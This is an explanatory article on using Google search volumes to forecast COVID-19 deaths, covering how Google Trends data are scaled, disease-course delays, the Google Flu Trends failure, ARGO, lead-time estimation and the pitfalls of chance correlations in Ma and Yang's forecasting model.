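# Google search volumes as predictors of COVID-19 deaths: how the method works and where it fails

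## What do Google search volumes record, and why might they foretell deaths?

Search volume measures how often people type a particular query into Google in a given place and period. Researchers have used it to track influenza since the late 2000s, and in early 2020 they began to do the same for COVID-19. The reasoning is that people who fall ill often search for a symptom ("loss of taste") or a place to get tested ("coronavirus test") before they see a doctor, and days or weeks before the official death count reflects their wave of infection. A rise in such searches might therefore warn of a rise in deaths. Researchers have also tried vaccination queries, such as "covid 19 vaccine", though these are less directly connected with illness.

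How good the warning is depends partly on what the numbers measure, and they are not counts of searches.

### How Google makes the figures

Most studies take their data from Google Trends, a free public website that charts interest in a query over time. In its help pages, Google describes the raw material as a largely unfiltered sample of real searches, since the full record would take too long to process. The company removes repeat searches that one person makes within a short period, filters out most automated traffic, and divides the searches for the query by all searches in the same place and period. It then rescales the result. As the Google News Initiative, the company's programme for journalists, explains, Google divides each point on the graph by the highest one, so the busiest day or week in the chosen window always scores 100. In symbols,

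$$\text{index}_t = 100 \times \frac{q_t/N_t}{\max_s\,(q_s/N_s)}$$

where $q_t$ is the number of searches for the query in period $t$, $N_t$ is the number of all searches in that period, and the maximum runs over the whole window. The invented figures below show what this does.

| Week | Searches for "loss of taste" | All searches | Share | Index, window of weeks 1–2 | Index, window of weeks 1–3 |
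|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 million | 0.02% | 67 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 6 million | 0.03% | 100 | 75 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 10 million | 0.04% | – | 100 |

Between weeks 1 and 2 the number of searches falls by a tenth, yet the index rises by half, because people searched much less for everything else. Conversely, if a lockdown sends everyone online, the index for a symptom can drop even as more people look it up. In the last column, a new peak in week 3 lowers the values for weeks 1 and 2, so a modeller who downloads the series every week cannot simply add the newest number to the old file.

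Google displays very rare queries as 0, so a 0 means there were too few searches to show, not necessarily none. Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, which can create false spikes for rare queries, especially in small places. Most importantly, the index doesn't record why people search, so a feverish person, a worried relative and a student writing an essay all add the same amount to it.

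Google also offers approved health researchers an interface that estimates a query's share of searches on a fixed scale instead of setting the peak to 100. These estimates are also based on a sample of searches.

*Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset* (Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset that Google released for the pandemic in September 2020. The dataset covers about 400 symptoms and related topics by country, state and county, or their equivalents. Google counts the searches related to each symptom, but at each geographic level a person counts at most once a day towards a given symptom in a given region, and at most three times a day in all. Google divides the total by the number of people who searched for anything in that region, then applies a scaling factor. This factor stays fixed after the first release, so later values can pass 100 and, unlike in Google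 Trends, old values do not change when a new peak arrives. Each region has its own factor, so a 60 in Ohio and a 60 in Texas may not represent the same share of searches.

To protect privacy, Google adds enough random noise to every count in this dataset to hide whether any one person's searches are in it. The noise has a standard deviation of about 25 searches for a country, 11 for a state and 4 for a county. That is trivial for a whole country, but about a fifth of the count in a county with 20 relevant searches a day. Google adds the same amount of noise to a weekly total as to a daily one, so over a week of 140 searches the error shrinks to about 3%. This is why sparsely populated places often get only weekly figures. Google also drops any value that has less than a 50% chance of being within 25% of the truth. As a result, *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart,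 Brooks and colleagues, 2021) could offer a signal for anosmia and ageusia (loss of smell and loss of taste) in fewer than 20% of US counties. *Google COVID-19 Vaccination Search Insights* (Bavadekar, Boulanger and colleagues, 2021) describes similar treatment of vaccination searches in a companion dataset.

### From infection to a recorded death

A death from COVID-19 comes at the end of a sequence of events that takes weeks, and any related Google search comes near the beginning. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled typical intervals between these events for modellers. The figures below come from the final version (March 2021) of CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020) and apply to people aged 65 and over, except where the table gives a figure for all ages.

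| Step | Typical timing | Range for the middle half of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | about 6 days before symptoms (mean, all ages) | – |
| First symptoms | day 0 | – |
| Search | from day 0; CDC gives no figure | – |
| Test | day 2 (median, all ages) | days 0–4 |
| Hospital admission | day 4 (median) | days 1–9 |
| Death | day 16 (median) | days 9–25 |
| Report of the death | 23 days after the death (median) | 4–59 days |

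An older patient who searches on the first day of symptoms thus does so about two weeks before a typical death and more than five weeks before that death is reported (these figures are approximate because medians do not add up exactly). In the same table, the search comes only about two days before the test. Searches precede deaths by weeks mostly because the disease kills slowly, and a count of positive tests gives most of the same warning. A forecaster who already has good case counts can gain from searches only the few days between symptoms and a published test result, plus whatever searches reveal about infections that are never tested.

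The intervals also change over time. Ward and Johnsen (2021), in *Understanding an evolving pandemic*, estimated that the mean time from infection to death in the United Kingdom was 19.6 days in the first wave, 24.7 in the summer of 2020 and 23.0 in the autumn. Their estimate for the following winter was 17.4 days, but the data stopped on 20 January 2021 and so missed later deaths. A model that corrects for this gives 22.7 days. A delay that fits one wave can therefore be wrong by about five days in the next. Reporting delays vary even more between places. Around 80% of UK deaths early in the epidemic reached the authorities within four days, according to *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, while the CDC's median delay was roughly three weeks.

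The people who search for symptoms may differ from the people who die. CDC's best estimate was 500 deaths per million infections at ages 18 to 49 and 90,000 per million at 65 and over. A care home resident may die without having searched for anything, while thousands of younger people look up their symptoms and recover. Symptom searches can indicate how much infection there is in the community. The number of deaths that follow also depends on who catches the virus, so two equal peaks in searches can precede peaks in deaths of very different sizes.

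Many modellers tried to predict cases instead, but in early 2020 case counts reflected the amount of testing as much as the spread of disease. The CDC estimated from antibody surveys at ten US sites that spring that there were about 11 infections for every reported case, with a range of 6 to 24 between sites. *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections* (Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv, 2022) estimated from deaths in several countries that unreported infections in March 2020 were probably at least ten times as numerous as reported cases. A state that doubled its testing could therefore double its case count with no change in the epidemic, and a model trained to predict cases from searches would partly be learning how much testing was done. Hospitals were far less likely to miss a death, so *covid19.Explorer*, a tool for exploring US pandemic data, treated deaths as the more reliable,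 though lagging, indicator.

Death counts were steadier than case counts, but they still depended somewhat on testing, especially on whether doctors tested patients after death, according to *Nowcasting fatal COVID-19 infections on a regional level in Germany* (2020). The definition of a COVID-19 death also changed. On 14 April 2020 the CDC began to count "probable" deaths without a laboratory result, and *Quantitative Relationship between Population Mobility and COVID-19 Growth Rate* (2020) lists this change among the pitfalls of mortality data. Such a change can make the death count jump without any matching change in searches.

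### What a forecast has to beat

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it predicts. For COVID-19 deaths, the usual horizons were one to four weeks. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined predictions from many research teams into death forecasts up to four weeks ahead (*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*).

The Hub also ran a baseline whose central prediction was the latest observed value. If 700 people died last week, this persistence forecast predicts 700 deaths for each of the next two weeks. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* uses the same rule as its reference. Persistence is crude but hard to beat when deaths change slowly. It fails when they turn sharply up or down, which is when an early signal from searches ought to help.

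An autoregressive model is a step up. It predicts a series from its own recent values, weighting each by an amount that it learns from past data. With three past weeks it reads

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \mu + \alpha_1 y_t + \alpha_2 y_{t-1} + \alpha_3 y_{t-2}$$

where $y_t$ is deaths in week $t$, $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ is the prediction for the next week, and $\mu$ and the $\alpha$s are the learned numbers. Modellers can add recent case counts to the right-hand side. They can also add a term $\beta x_t$ for a search volume $x_t$, and the value of the searches is then the amount by which the error shrinks when that term goes in. A fair test uses vintage data, the figures exactly as they stood on the day of the forecast, because health agencies go on revising their counts for weeks.

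Two measures of error recur in this literature. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Suppose one model misses by 10 deaths in each of four weeks, and another is exactly right for three weeks and misses by 40 in the fourth. Both have an MAE of 10, but the RMSE is 10 for the first model and 20 for the second. Researchers often divide a model's error by that of the persistence forecast, so a ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate.

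Many early studies instead reported correlation, which measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their size. A forecast that was always double the true number of deaths would have a correlation of 1 but would be useless to a hospital. A correlation calculated over a finished period also benefits from hindsight, because the analyst chooses the query and the delay after seeing the whole curve.

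*COVID-19 predictability in the United States using Google Trends time series* (Mavragani and Gkillas, 2020) illustrates the problem. It compares searches on the topic "Coronavirus (virus)" with the ratio of cumulative deaths to cumulative cases between early March and 15 April 2020, then regresses that ratio on the previous value of the search index and a time trend. The correlation was −0.71 for the country as a whole, −0.59 in New York and +0.46 in Oregon. More searching therefore went with a lower ratio in some states and a higher one in others, so a forecaster in a new state would not know which sign to expect. The regressions also describe only the six weeks of data they were fitted to. The paper concludes that its models "exhibit strong COVID-19 predictability", but the results are evidence only of an association in one unusual spring.

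### Google Flu Trends and the origin of ARGO

Influenza had already supplied a lesson on this point. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a website that estimated current flu levels from searches, and Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, set out the method. Their target was the CDC's weekly percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, which appeared one to two weeks late. They took 50 million common queries and tested how well each one, alone, reproduced that percentage in nine US regions. The 45 best went into a single sum, and one equation linked it to the flu:

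$$\text{logit}(I(t)) = \alpha\,\text{logit}(Q(t)) + \varepsilon$$

Here $I(t)$ is the percentage of visits, $Q(t)$ is the share of all searches that the 45 queries make up, $\varepsilon$ is the error, and the logit is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The selection used no medical knowledge, so the top 100 queries included "high school basketball", whose season coincides with the flu's. The estimates still had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures on 42 weeks of held-out data, but Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people could inflate them.

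In the winter of 2012–13, the system's estimate was at one point more than double the CDC's, according to *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 critique in *Science*. Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, which is too long for a single media scare to explain. The critique puts more weight on changes to the search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses for symptoms, and either change could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. The critique also points out that with 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, many queries were bound to match by chance.

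Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, measured the failure. In the 2012–13 season, the Flu Trends estimates had a correlation of 0.926 with the CDC series, slightly higher than the 0.924 of a persistence forecast, but their RMSE was 4.45 times as large as that forecast's. Yang and colleagues attributed the errors to three faults in the model. It did not adjust as new CDC reports came in, it ignored the flu's own recent course, and it combined all its queries into one variable, so it could not follow changes in how people search. Google's account was compatible with this. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, acknowledged the overprediction and explained that the company had retrained the original model only once a year and had not given it official data during the season. A revised version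 for 2014–15 did use official data during the season. In August 2015 Google stopped publishing estimates and announced, in Google Research's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), that it would pass its search signals to research partners, including the CDC. It gave no reason for closing the service, and *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the service's bad reputation is probably undeserved.

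In response, Yang and colleagues developed ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data). This autoregressive model combines flu levels from recent weeks and past seasons with 100 individual search queries, each with its own weight. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to zero, so the model uses about 14 queries in an average week. It re-estimates the weights each week from the latest two years of data, so a query's weight can shrink when it stops tracking the flu.

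From 2009 to 2015, ARGO's root-mean-square error was 0.61 times that of the persistence forecast, compared with 0.96 for a plain autoregressive model using three past weeks and 2.2 for Flu Trends. Part of ARGO's gain came from seasonal history, which the plain model lacked, rather than from search data. Surges of public interest still affected ARGO's estimates. In the 2012–13 season it missed the peak by a week, while Flu Trends missed it by about four weeks.

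ARGO's task was also easier than forecasting deaths. It estimated flu in the current week, before the official figure came out, and it could use data from years of earlier seasons. In the spring of 2020 there was no earlier season of COVID-19 to use, and modellers wanted to predict deaths that had not yet happened.

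## Which searches rise before COVID-19 deaths, and by how long?

COVID-19 had no earlier seasons to learn from, so modellers had to use data from the pandemic itself to find which searches rose before deaths and by how many days. They shifted the search data forward in time, a day or a week at each step, until it matched the death data as closely as possible, and took the total shift as the lead time. This simple method can go wrong in ways that aren't apparent from the lead time alone.

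### Estimating a lead time

Suppose that a region records the following searches and deaths over eight weeks. The figures are invented.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "loss of smell" (index) | 10 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Deaths | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 110 | 190 | 150 | 90 |

To test a shift of one week, the analyst pairs the searches of week 1 with the deaths of week 2, the searches of week 2 with the deaths of week 3, and so on, then calculates the correlation across the pairs. In symbols, the analyst looks for the shift $k$ that maximises

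$$r(k) = \text{corr}(x_t,\; y_{t+k})$$

where, as before, $x_t$ is search volume and $y_t$ is deaths in week $t$.

| Shift | Pairs of weeks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 8 | −0.04 |
| 1 week | 7 | 0.54 |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 0.99 |
| 3 weeks | 5 | 0.59 |

Searches rise an estimated two weeks before deaths. The correlation between searches and deaths in the same week is almost zero, so an analyst who compared only those figures would have discarded a very good predictor.

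Some researchers instead fit the regression line $y_t = a + b\,x_{t-k}$ for each shift and take the shift with the lowest mean squared error as the query's optimal lag. If every shift uses the same days of deaths, this error equals the variance of deaths multiplied by $1 - r(k)^2$. Regression and correlation then choose the same shift unless the strongest correlation is negative, because the error doesn't depend on the sign of $r(k)$. In the example, the line for a two-week shift is roughly 14 deaths plus 1.8 for each point of the search index, so the searches of weeks 7 and 8 give forecasts of about 50 deaths for week 9 and 32 for week 10.

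Some shift always gives the highest correlation, even between unrelated series. If each series has a single peak, the best shift is roughly the distance between the peaks. Suppose a news story had caused a burst of searches for another query, with weekly values of 60, 100, 70, 40, 20, 10, 10 and 10. These searches would match the same deaths best at a shift of four weeks, with a correlation of 0.98 over the four remaining pairs, even if none of the searchers were ill. The usual safeguard is to check several waves, since an accidental match is unlikely to recur at the same shift each time.

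### Loss of smell and taste

Only a few studies cover several waves. *Longitudinal Association of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death with Online Search* (Toomre, Kandula and Shaman, 2023) tracks searches for "loss of smell", "loss of taste" and the medical terms for them in Australia, Canada, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States from early 2020 to late summer 2022. It uses these symptoms because few other common illnesses cause them suddenly. It cites a survey of US Navy personnel in which the odds of infection were about ten times as high among people who reported a new loss of smell or taste. Many people who search for "loss of taste" have probably lost their sense of smell, which provides much of what we experience as flavour. In tests of patients with acute COVID-19, 72% had an impaired sense of smell and only 19% had an impaired sense of taste.

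Toomre and colleagues found that searches peaked two to three weeks before both hospitalisations and deaths. They used weekly figures from Google's interface for health researchers, whose fixed scale allows comparison between waves. They tested every shift of up to six weeks in either direction, so they could have found that searches followed deaths. The correlations were between 0.68 and 0.85 in all five countries, so searches accounted for roughly half to three-quarters of the variation in the outcomes (the square of the correlation). The pattern held for most individual years as well as for the whole period, and in the United States it lasted through the first Omicron wave.

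These correlations were found in hindsight, and weeks within one wave resemble each other, so some 130 weeks of data amount to far fewer than 130 independent observations. The association was also weak where few people were dying, as in Australia in 2020. Hardly anyone there was ill, so curiosity and worry probably drove most of the searches. In the CDC's table of typical intervals, death came about 12 days after hospital admission, so searches should run further ahead of deaths than of hospitalisations. But the reported lead of two to three weeks covers both outcomes and five countries, which makes it too coarse to show the difference. Toomre and colleagues suggest that the searches may be a better indicator of infections than of deaths, and they warn that anyone using them for prediction would have to keep checking that the association persisted.

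### Other symptoms in the first wave

A broader set of symptoms gave a similar answer for the spring of 2020. In *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2021) built a single search score for each of eight countries: the five that Toomre and colleagues studied, plus France, Greece and Italy. They weighted searches for each of 19 symptoms by how often the symptom occurred in a survey of 381 early British patients. Searches that named the disease or the virus formed a separate group with a weight of 1. The weights came from patients, not national statistics, so the score was not tuned to match any country's deaths. The team then reduced the part of the score that seemed to come from news coverage and shifted the official series back one day at a time to find the highest correlation.

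On average, the score rose 22.1 days before deaths, with an uncertainty interval of 17.4 to 26.9 days and a correlation of 0.85. It rose 16.7 days before confirmed cases. The difference of about five days is much shorter than the 14 days between test and death in the CDC's medians, probably because several countries at first tested mainly people who were already seriously ill. Lampos and colleagues compare the difference with the 5 to 11 days that other researchers had found between hospital admission and death.

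The lead over cases varied widely between countries. It was 6 days in Australia, 10 in France, 20 in the United States, 24 in the United Kingdom and 31 in Canada. In South Africa the lead was 53 days, and the team left that country out of the averages. They suggest that limited testing or unequal internet access might explain the long lead. South Africans may also have searched during the worldwide alarm of March, well before the virus had spread widely there. Early worry can account for part of an apparent lead in other countries too. Lampos and colleagues observe that people in most of the countries they studied showed concern before infections rose quickly, and the average lead over cases was 1.7 days longer without their adjustment for news.

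Rare symptoms were more informative than common ones in a comparison of individual queries that pooled data from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Loss of smell was among the five symptoms that contributed most to estimates of confirmed cases, and loss of taste joined the top five for deaths. Cough, fever and fatigue were not near the top for either, although they are typical of the disease. The likely reason is that few people search for rare symptoms in ordinary times, so extra searches during an epidemic stand out. If 1,000 people in a town look up "cough" in an ordinary week and the epidemic adds 60, the total rises by 6%, which a bad week for colds could also produce. The same 60 added to 10 ordinary searches for "loss of smell" would raise the total sevenfold.

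A high-ranking query is not necessarily a sign of infection. Searches about staying at home correlated more strongly with cases (0.61) than searches about loss of smell did (0.49). Rash and pink eye also ranked high. Diarrhoea received a large negative weight in the estimates of deaths, although it can be a symptom of COVID-19. The data covered only one wave in each country, so any search that rose or fell steadily during that spring could receive a weight.

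### Comparing one state with another

National news reaches every state at about the same time, but the virus did not, so comparing states can help separate searches caused by illness from searches caused by publicity. *Associations between Google Search Trends for Symptoms and COVID-19* (Abbas, Morland and colleagues, 2021) partly does this, using Google's symptom dataset for the 50 US states and Washington, DC, from March to October 2020. Its measure, called dynamic correlation, subtracts the average of all states on each date before comparing two sets of curves. The result shows whether states with unusually many searches for a symptom also had unusually many cases or deaths. This removes any surge that was equal everywhere, but not the effect of stronger local coverage in a badly affected state.

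Abbas and colleagues chose nine symptoms whose search volumes were strongly associated with both cases and deaths, and recalculated the correlation between searches and deaths 0 to 30 days later. For every symptom, the correlation rose with the delay, peaked between 13 and 23 days, and then fell. The peak came at about 15 days for pneumonia and for hypoxia and hypoxemia, two terms for a shortage of oxygen. It came at around 23 days for the other six, which included loss of smell, loss of taste and shortness of breath.

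This order makes medical sense because people look up pneumonia or low oxygen when the illness has become serious, which is closer to a possible death. Searches for oxygen and pneumonia correlated most strongly with confirmed cases when there was no delay between the two, as one would expect if patients were tested at about the time they became seriously ill.

On 25 June 2020 New Jersey added 1,854 probable deaths at once, which created a second peak in its death data that no wave of infections had caused. With 422 search series to choose from, some also matched deaths by accident, as happened with Google Flu Trends. Dry skin, bruises, nodules and genital warts all appeared in the lists of the 15 strongest associations. The ranking alone would not make the 23-day lead time for loss of smell credible, but that result also agrees with a medical explanation and with other studies.

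### Searches for the virus itself

Queries such as "coronavirus" and "covid" have the highest volumes but are harder to interpret. The comparison of US states by Mavragani and Gkillas gives no lead time for deaths, but it shows that general interest in the virus was already falling while the epidemic was still growing.

Ziakas and Mylonakis (2024), in *Public interest trends for COVID-19 and pandemic trajectory*, extended the comparison to almost three years, from January 2020 to the autumn of 2022. They combined searches for "coronavirus" and "covid" into one series for each state and used dynamic time warping to compare its shape with those of weekly deaths and cases. This algorithm can match each week of searches with a week of deaths up to eight weeks away, and that gap can vary over the series. On a scale where 1 means identical shapes, the median similarity was 0.78 for deaths and 0.74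 for cases. Similarity exceeded 0.80 in 19 of the 51 areas for deaths and in 4 for cases.

These figures are not correlations and cannot be compared with the 0.68 to 0.85 for loss of smell and taste. A method that can stretch and squeeze the time axis finds agreement more easily than one that must apply the same delay throughout. It also gives no single lead time, because the delay can vary. Ziakas and Mylonakis report from their graphs that searches changed before mortality did, but not by how many days.

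Their data also give a reason to doubt that these general queries measure local illness. Search interest rose and fell in nearly the same pattern in every state, with an index of agreement of 0.94 out of a possible 1, but the epidemics varied more. Abbas and colleagues report that daily deaths in New York reached 52 per million in mid-April 2020, while the average across nine southern and western states, including Arizona, Florida and Texas, was 3 per million in April and 7 in late July. If residents had searched mainly because they or their neighbours were ill, their searches should have differed more. Interest everywhere peaked in March 2020, then fluctuated around a fifth of that level, rose briefly when Omicron emerged, and fell to about a tenth. As a result, the searches underestimated the peaks of deaths in later waves.

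### Optimal lags for individual queries

*COVID-19 Forecasts Using Internet Search Information in the United States* (Ma and Yang, 2021) gives the most detailed list of lags for deaths. Ma and Yang began with 256 popular queries related to the pandemic and removed the less common half. For each remaining query, they regressed daily US deaths on the search volume 4 to 35 days earlier and kept the lag with the lowest error. They used data from April to June 2020 because news and curiosity had driven so much of the earlier searching. They then kept the 23 queries whose correlation with deaths at the chosen lag was above 0.5.

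A later paper, *COVID-19 and Influenza Joint Forecasts Using Internet Search Information* (Ma, Ning and Yang, 2022), reports the lags for both confirmed cases and deaths from the same three months. The table below combines both sets for eleven queries.

| Query | Correlation with deaths | Lag to deaths (days) | Lag to cases (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss of taste | 0.91 | 24 | 11 |
| loss of smell | 0.88 | 25 | 10 |
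| pneumonia | 0.76 | 28 | 34 |
| cough | 0.70 | 24 | 4 |
| fever | 0.65 | 24 | 4 |
| sore throat | 0.64 | 30 | 8 |
| rapid covid 19 | 0.78 | 28 | 8 |
| coronavirus test | 0.63 | 30 | 35 |
| coronavirus cases | 0.62 | 30 | 35 |
| covid 19 vaccine | 0.82 | 7 | 34 |
| coronavirus vaccine | 0.55 | 5 | 4 |

Searches for loss of taste and smell again give the best results. Their lags of 24 and 25 days are close to the 23 days Abbas and colleagues found by comparing states and the 22 days Lampos and colleagues found across countries, and a little longer than the two to three weeks found over several waves. They also fit the course of the disease, since the lag to deaths exceeds the lag to cases by 13 days for loss of taste and 15 for loss of smell, close to the CDC's interval between a test and a death.

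Ma and Yang interpret the list as a medical sequence, in which searches about tests and cases rise more than four weeks before deaths, those about mild symptoms three to four weeks before, and those about severe symptoms two to three weeks before. Their figures only partly support this. Pneumonia is the most serious condition on the list, yet its lag is longer than those of cough and fever, and nearly twice the 15 days that Abbas and colleagues found. Related searches can also have different lags, such as 15 days for "Robitussin", a cough medicine, and 24 for "cough", or 13 days for "coronavirus exposure" and 24 for "exposed to coronavirus".

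Small changes in wording also made large differences to the correlations. "Symptoms of the covid 19" had a correlation of 0.64 with deaths, but "symptoms of covid 19" had 0.05 and "covid 19 symptoms" had 0.01. Sick people have no obvious reason to prefer the version with the extra "the". Chance is a better explanation. Testing about 128 queries at 32 lags each takes some 4,000 regressions, all on the same 91 days of deaths. Some queries would pass the threshold of 0.5 by luck, especially since the deaths followed a single smooth curve.

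### Does "coronavirus test" really lead deaths by 30 days?

The 30-day lag for "coronavirus test" deserves more scrutiny than the others because such an early warning would be very valuable. A lead longer than one patient's illness is possible in principle. Younger people who search may infect older people who die, and each infection takes about six days to produce symptoms, so searches could rise one or two rounds of transmission before severe illness does. However, that should lengthen the lag for symptom queries equally. People usually look for a test when they feel ill or soon afterwards, so "coronavirus test" ought to have about the same lag as "cough" or "fever", or a slightly shorter one, but its lag is six days longer. People who seek a test after contact with an infected person might search before they have symptoms, but then "exposed to coronavirus" should also have a 30-day lag,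 and its lag is 24 days, the same as for "cough".

The 30-day lag for "coronavirus test" may instead be the time between the national alarm and the national peak in deaths, as with the invented burst of news searches above. Ma and Yang note that searches related to COVID-19 jumped in mid-March 2020, when the epidemic first hit the United States. Daily deaths, averaged over the states, peaked about 30 days later, in mid-April. "Coronavirus cases" and "covid 19 cases" also have lags of exactly 30 days, and people type those to follow the news, not to deal with their own illness.

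Leaving out the weeks before April was meant to prevent this, but it may not have. Ma and Yang do not make clear whether the cut-off applies to searches as well as deaths. If it applies only to deaths, a 30-day lag matches the deaths of 1 April with the searches of 2 March, so the data still include the mid-March surge. If it applies to both, the first usable deaths are those of 1 May, after the peak. The regression then compares two months of mostly falling deaths with searches from April and May, so any query that was also becoming less popular could fit well.

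The lags to cases are the clearest reason for caution. "Coronavirus test" has an optimal lag of 35 days to cases and 30 to deaths, which, taken literally, would put deaths five days before cases. For most queries the lag to cases is much shorter than the lag to deaths, as Ma and colleagues describe, but for 7 of the 23 it is longer, including "pneumonia", "covid 19" and "robitussin". The 35-day value is also suspect because it was the longest lag allowed in Ma and Yang's earlier paper, whose procedure the later one follows. When the best value is at the end of the range, the error was still falling at that limit, so the true best lag may be longer or may not exist. Three more queries, "cough", "fever" and "coronavirus vaccine", have the minimum lag of 4 days to cases, so those searches may have risen at the same time as cases or even after them.

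People's reasons for searching for tests also changed as testing did. In the spring of 2020 tests were scarce in many places, so people might have searched for one because they wanted a test, were worried or had symptoms. Later, people needed tests to travel or return to work, and others bought kits to use at home. There is no particular reason to expect a lag estimated in one of these periods to hold in the next. The 30-day lag may still have helped a model describe the first wave, but it is weak evidence that searches for tests can predict deaths a month ahead.

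### What vaccination searches meant

Vaccination queries had the shortest lags to deaths, 5 days for "coronavirus vaccine" and 7 for "covid 19 vaccine". The correlation for "covid 19 vaccine" was 0.82, the fourth highest of all the queries and above those for pneumonia, cough and fever. Nobody in the general public could get a COVID-19 vaccine between April and June 2020, and people searching for one were asking when it would come. Ma and Yang attribute the short lags to general concern, intensified by news coverage and sudden rises in cases or deaths.

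If that is right, the influence may have run mainly from deaths to searches. Rising deaths lead to alarming headlines, and readers then look for news of a vaccine. Searches would then follow deaths, and the best shift would be negative. Ma and Yang could not have found this, because the shortest lag they tried was 4 days ahead. When the true best shift lies below the range tested, the regression tends to choose a value near the bottom of that range, as 5 and 7 are. Deaths change slowly from week to week, so a query that reacts to this week's deaths can still correlate well with next week's and look like a predictor, although it mostly repeats what the death count already shows.

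The meaning of vaccine searches changed when vaccination began in December 2020. People could now be looking for an appointment, checking whether they were eligible or worrying about side effects. Google's dataset of vaccination searches counts searches about getting a vaccine separately from those about safety and side effects. None of these purposes has an obvious link with the searcher's own infection. Searches for appointments might even have risen while vaccination was helping to reduce deaths, which would turn a positive association with deaths into a negative one.

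No study discussed here tested this by estimating the lag again after vaccines arrived. The journal version of Ma and Yang's paper, *COVID-19 forecasts using Internet search information in the United States* (2022), used data up to March 2022 but kept the lags from the spring of 2020. Their model could change the weight of "covid 19 vaccine" as new data came in, but it still used the delay between searches and deaths that had fitted best before there was a vaccine.

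## How is a death forecast built from search data?

Ma and Yang chose those fixed delays and several other parts of their model only once, using data from spring 2020. The remaining parts change with every new forecast. The model adapts ARGO, the flu method described earlier, to COVID-19. It converts Google's figures into expected deaths for each of the next four weeks, first for the United States and then for each state.

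### From 256 queries to 23

The 256 candidate queries covered symptoms, general terms for the disease, pandemic policies and medical resources. Ma and Yang downloaded a daily series for each from Google Trends and dropped the less common half of the queries.

They then replaced outliers in the remaining series with the average of the previous three days. A high value counts as an outlier only if it exceeds the 99.9th percentile of the query's values and is more than three standard deviations above the average of the past week. A low value only has to fall below the 1st percentile. Suppose the index for "cough" has averaged 40 over the past week, with a standard deviation of 5. The limit is then 40 + 3 × 5 = 55, so a reading of 54 stays, whatever its percentile. They would replace a reading of 90 with a value close to 40 if it is also above the 99.9th percentile.

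Ma and Yang treat the two directions differently because they think a sudden rise in searches is more likely to be real than a sudden fall, which often means only that Google's sample contained too few searches. (The published paper describes the filter as stricter on high values. The preprint describes it as stricter on low ones, which is what the thresholds imply.)

The study's COVID-19 data cover 775 days, so only the single highest day in a search series can exceed the 99.9th percentile, while about eight days can fall below the 1st. The filter can therefore remove a one-day glitch, but it would leave almost all of a week of news-driven searches in the data. Researchers are still working on how to clean these data, which is the main subject of *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, a 2025 paper on flu.

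Ma and Yang then assigned each remaining query its optimal lag, between 4 and 35 days. Including every lag of every query would have produced some 4,100 predictors, while the model is fitted to only 56 days of data at a time. With so many predictors, it could match past data almost perfectly by chance and then forecast badly, which is known as overfitting.

The preprint's supplement lists 27 queries that passed the final filter, a correlation with deaths above 0.5, but the model uses only 23 of them. It omits "strep throat", "upper respiratory", "the covid 19" and "bronchitis", even though "bronchitis" has a correlation of 0.72, higher than that of "cough". Ma and Yang give no reason for leaving them out.

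This test also checks each query separately, but the forecast combines queries with past deaths and cases. A query can therefore pass without adding new information, as the vaccination searches may have done, and a query that adds a little can fail.

### The equation

Let $T$ be today and $l$ the horizon in days. The forecast of deaths on day $T+l$ is

$$\hat{y}_{T+l} = \mu + \sum_{i=0}^{6}\alpha_i\, y_{T-i} + \sum_{j}\beta_j\, c_{T+l-j} + \sum_{k=1}^{23}\delta_k\, X_{k,\,T+l-O_k} + \sum_{r=1}^{6}\gamma_r\, D_{r,\,T+l}$$

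where $y$ is daily deaths, $c$ is daily new cases, $X_k$ is the volume of query $k$, $O_k$ is that query's optimal lag, and $D_r$ marks the day of the week. The other Greek letters are weights that the model learns.

| Term | Data | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | none (a constant) | 1 |
| $\alpha$ | deaths on each of the last seven days | 7 |
| $\beta$ | new cases 7, 14, 21 and 28 days before the target day | 4 |
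| $\delta$ | each query's volume, at its own lag before the target day | 23 |
| $\gamma$ | whether the target day is a Monday, a Tuesday and so on up to Saturday | 6 |

In the equation, lags for deaths run back from today, while lags for cases and searches run back from the day being predicted. A forecast 14 days ahead therefore uses searches from 10 days ago for a query with a 24-day lag. The equation includes weekday terms because health departments report deaths unevenly over the week. Each term equals 1 on its day and 0 otherwise, and Sunday has no term because the constant covers it.

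For a national forecast, Ma and Yang fit a separate regression for each day from 1 to 28 days ahead. They add the forecasts for days 1 to 7 to get the first week's deaths, days 8 to 14 to get the second week's, and so on. The death and case counts come from the *New York Times*, which did not revise its past figures. They also tested hospital admissions as a predictor but left them out of the main model because state data were less available.

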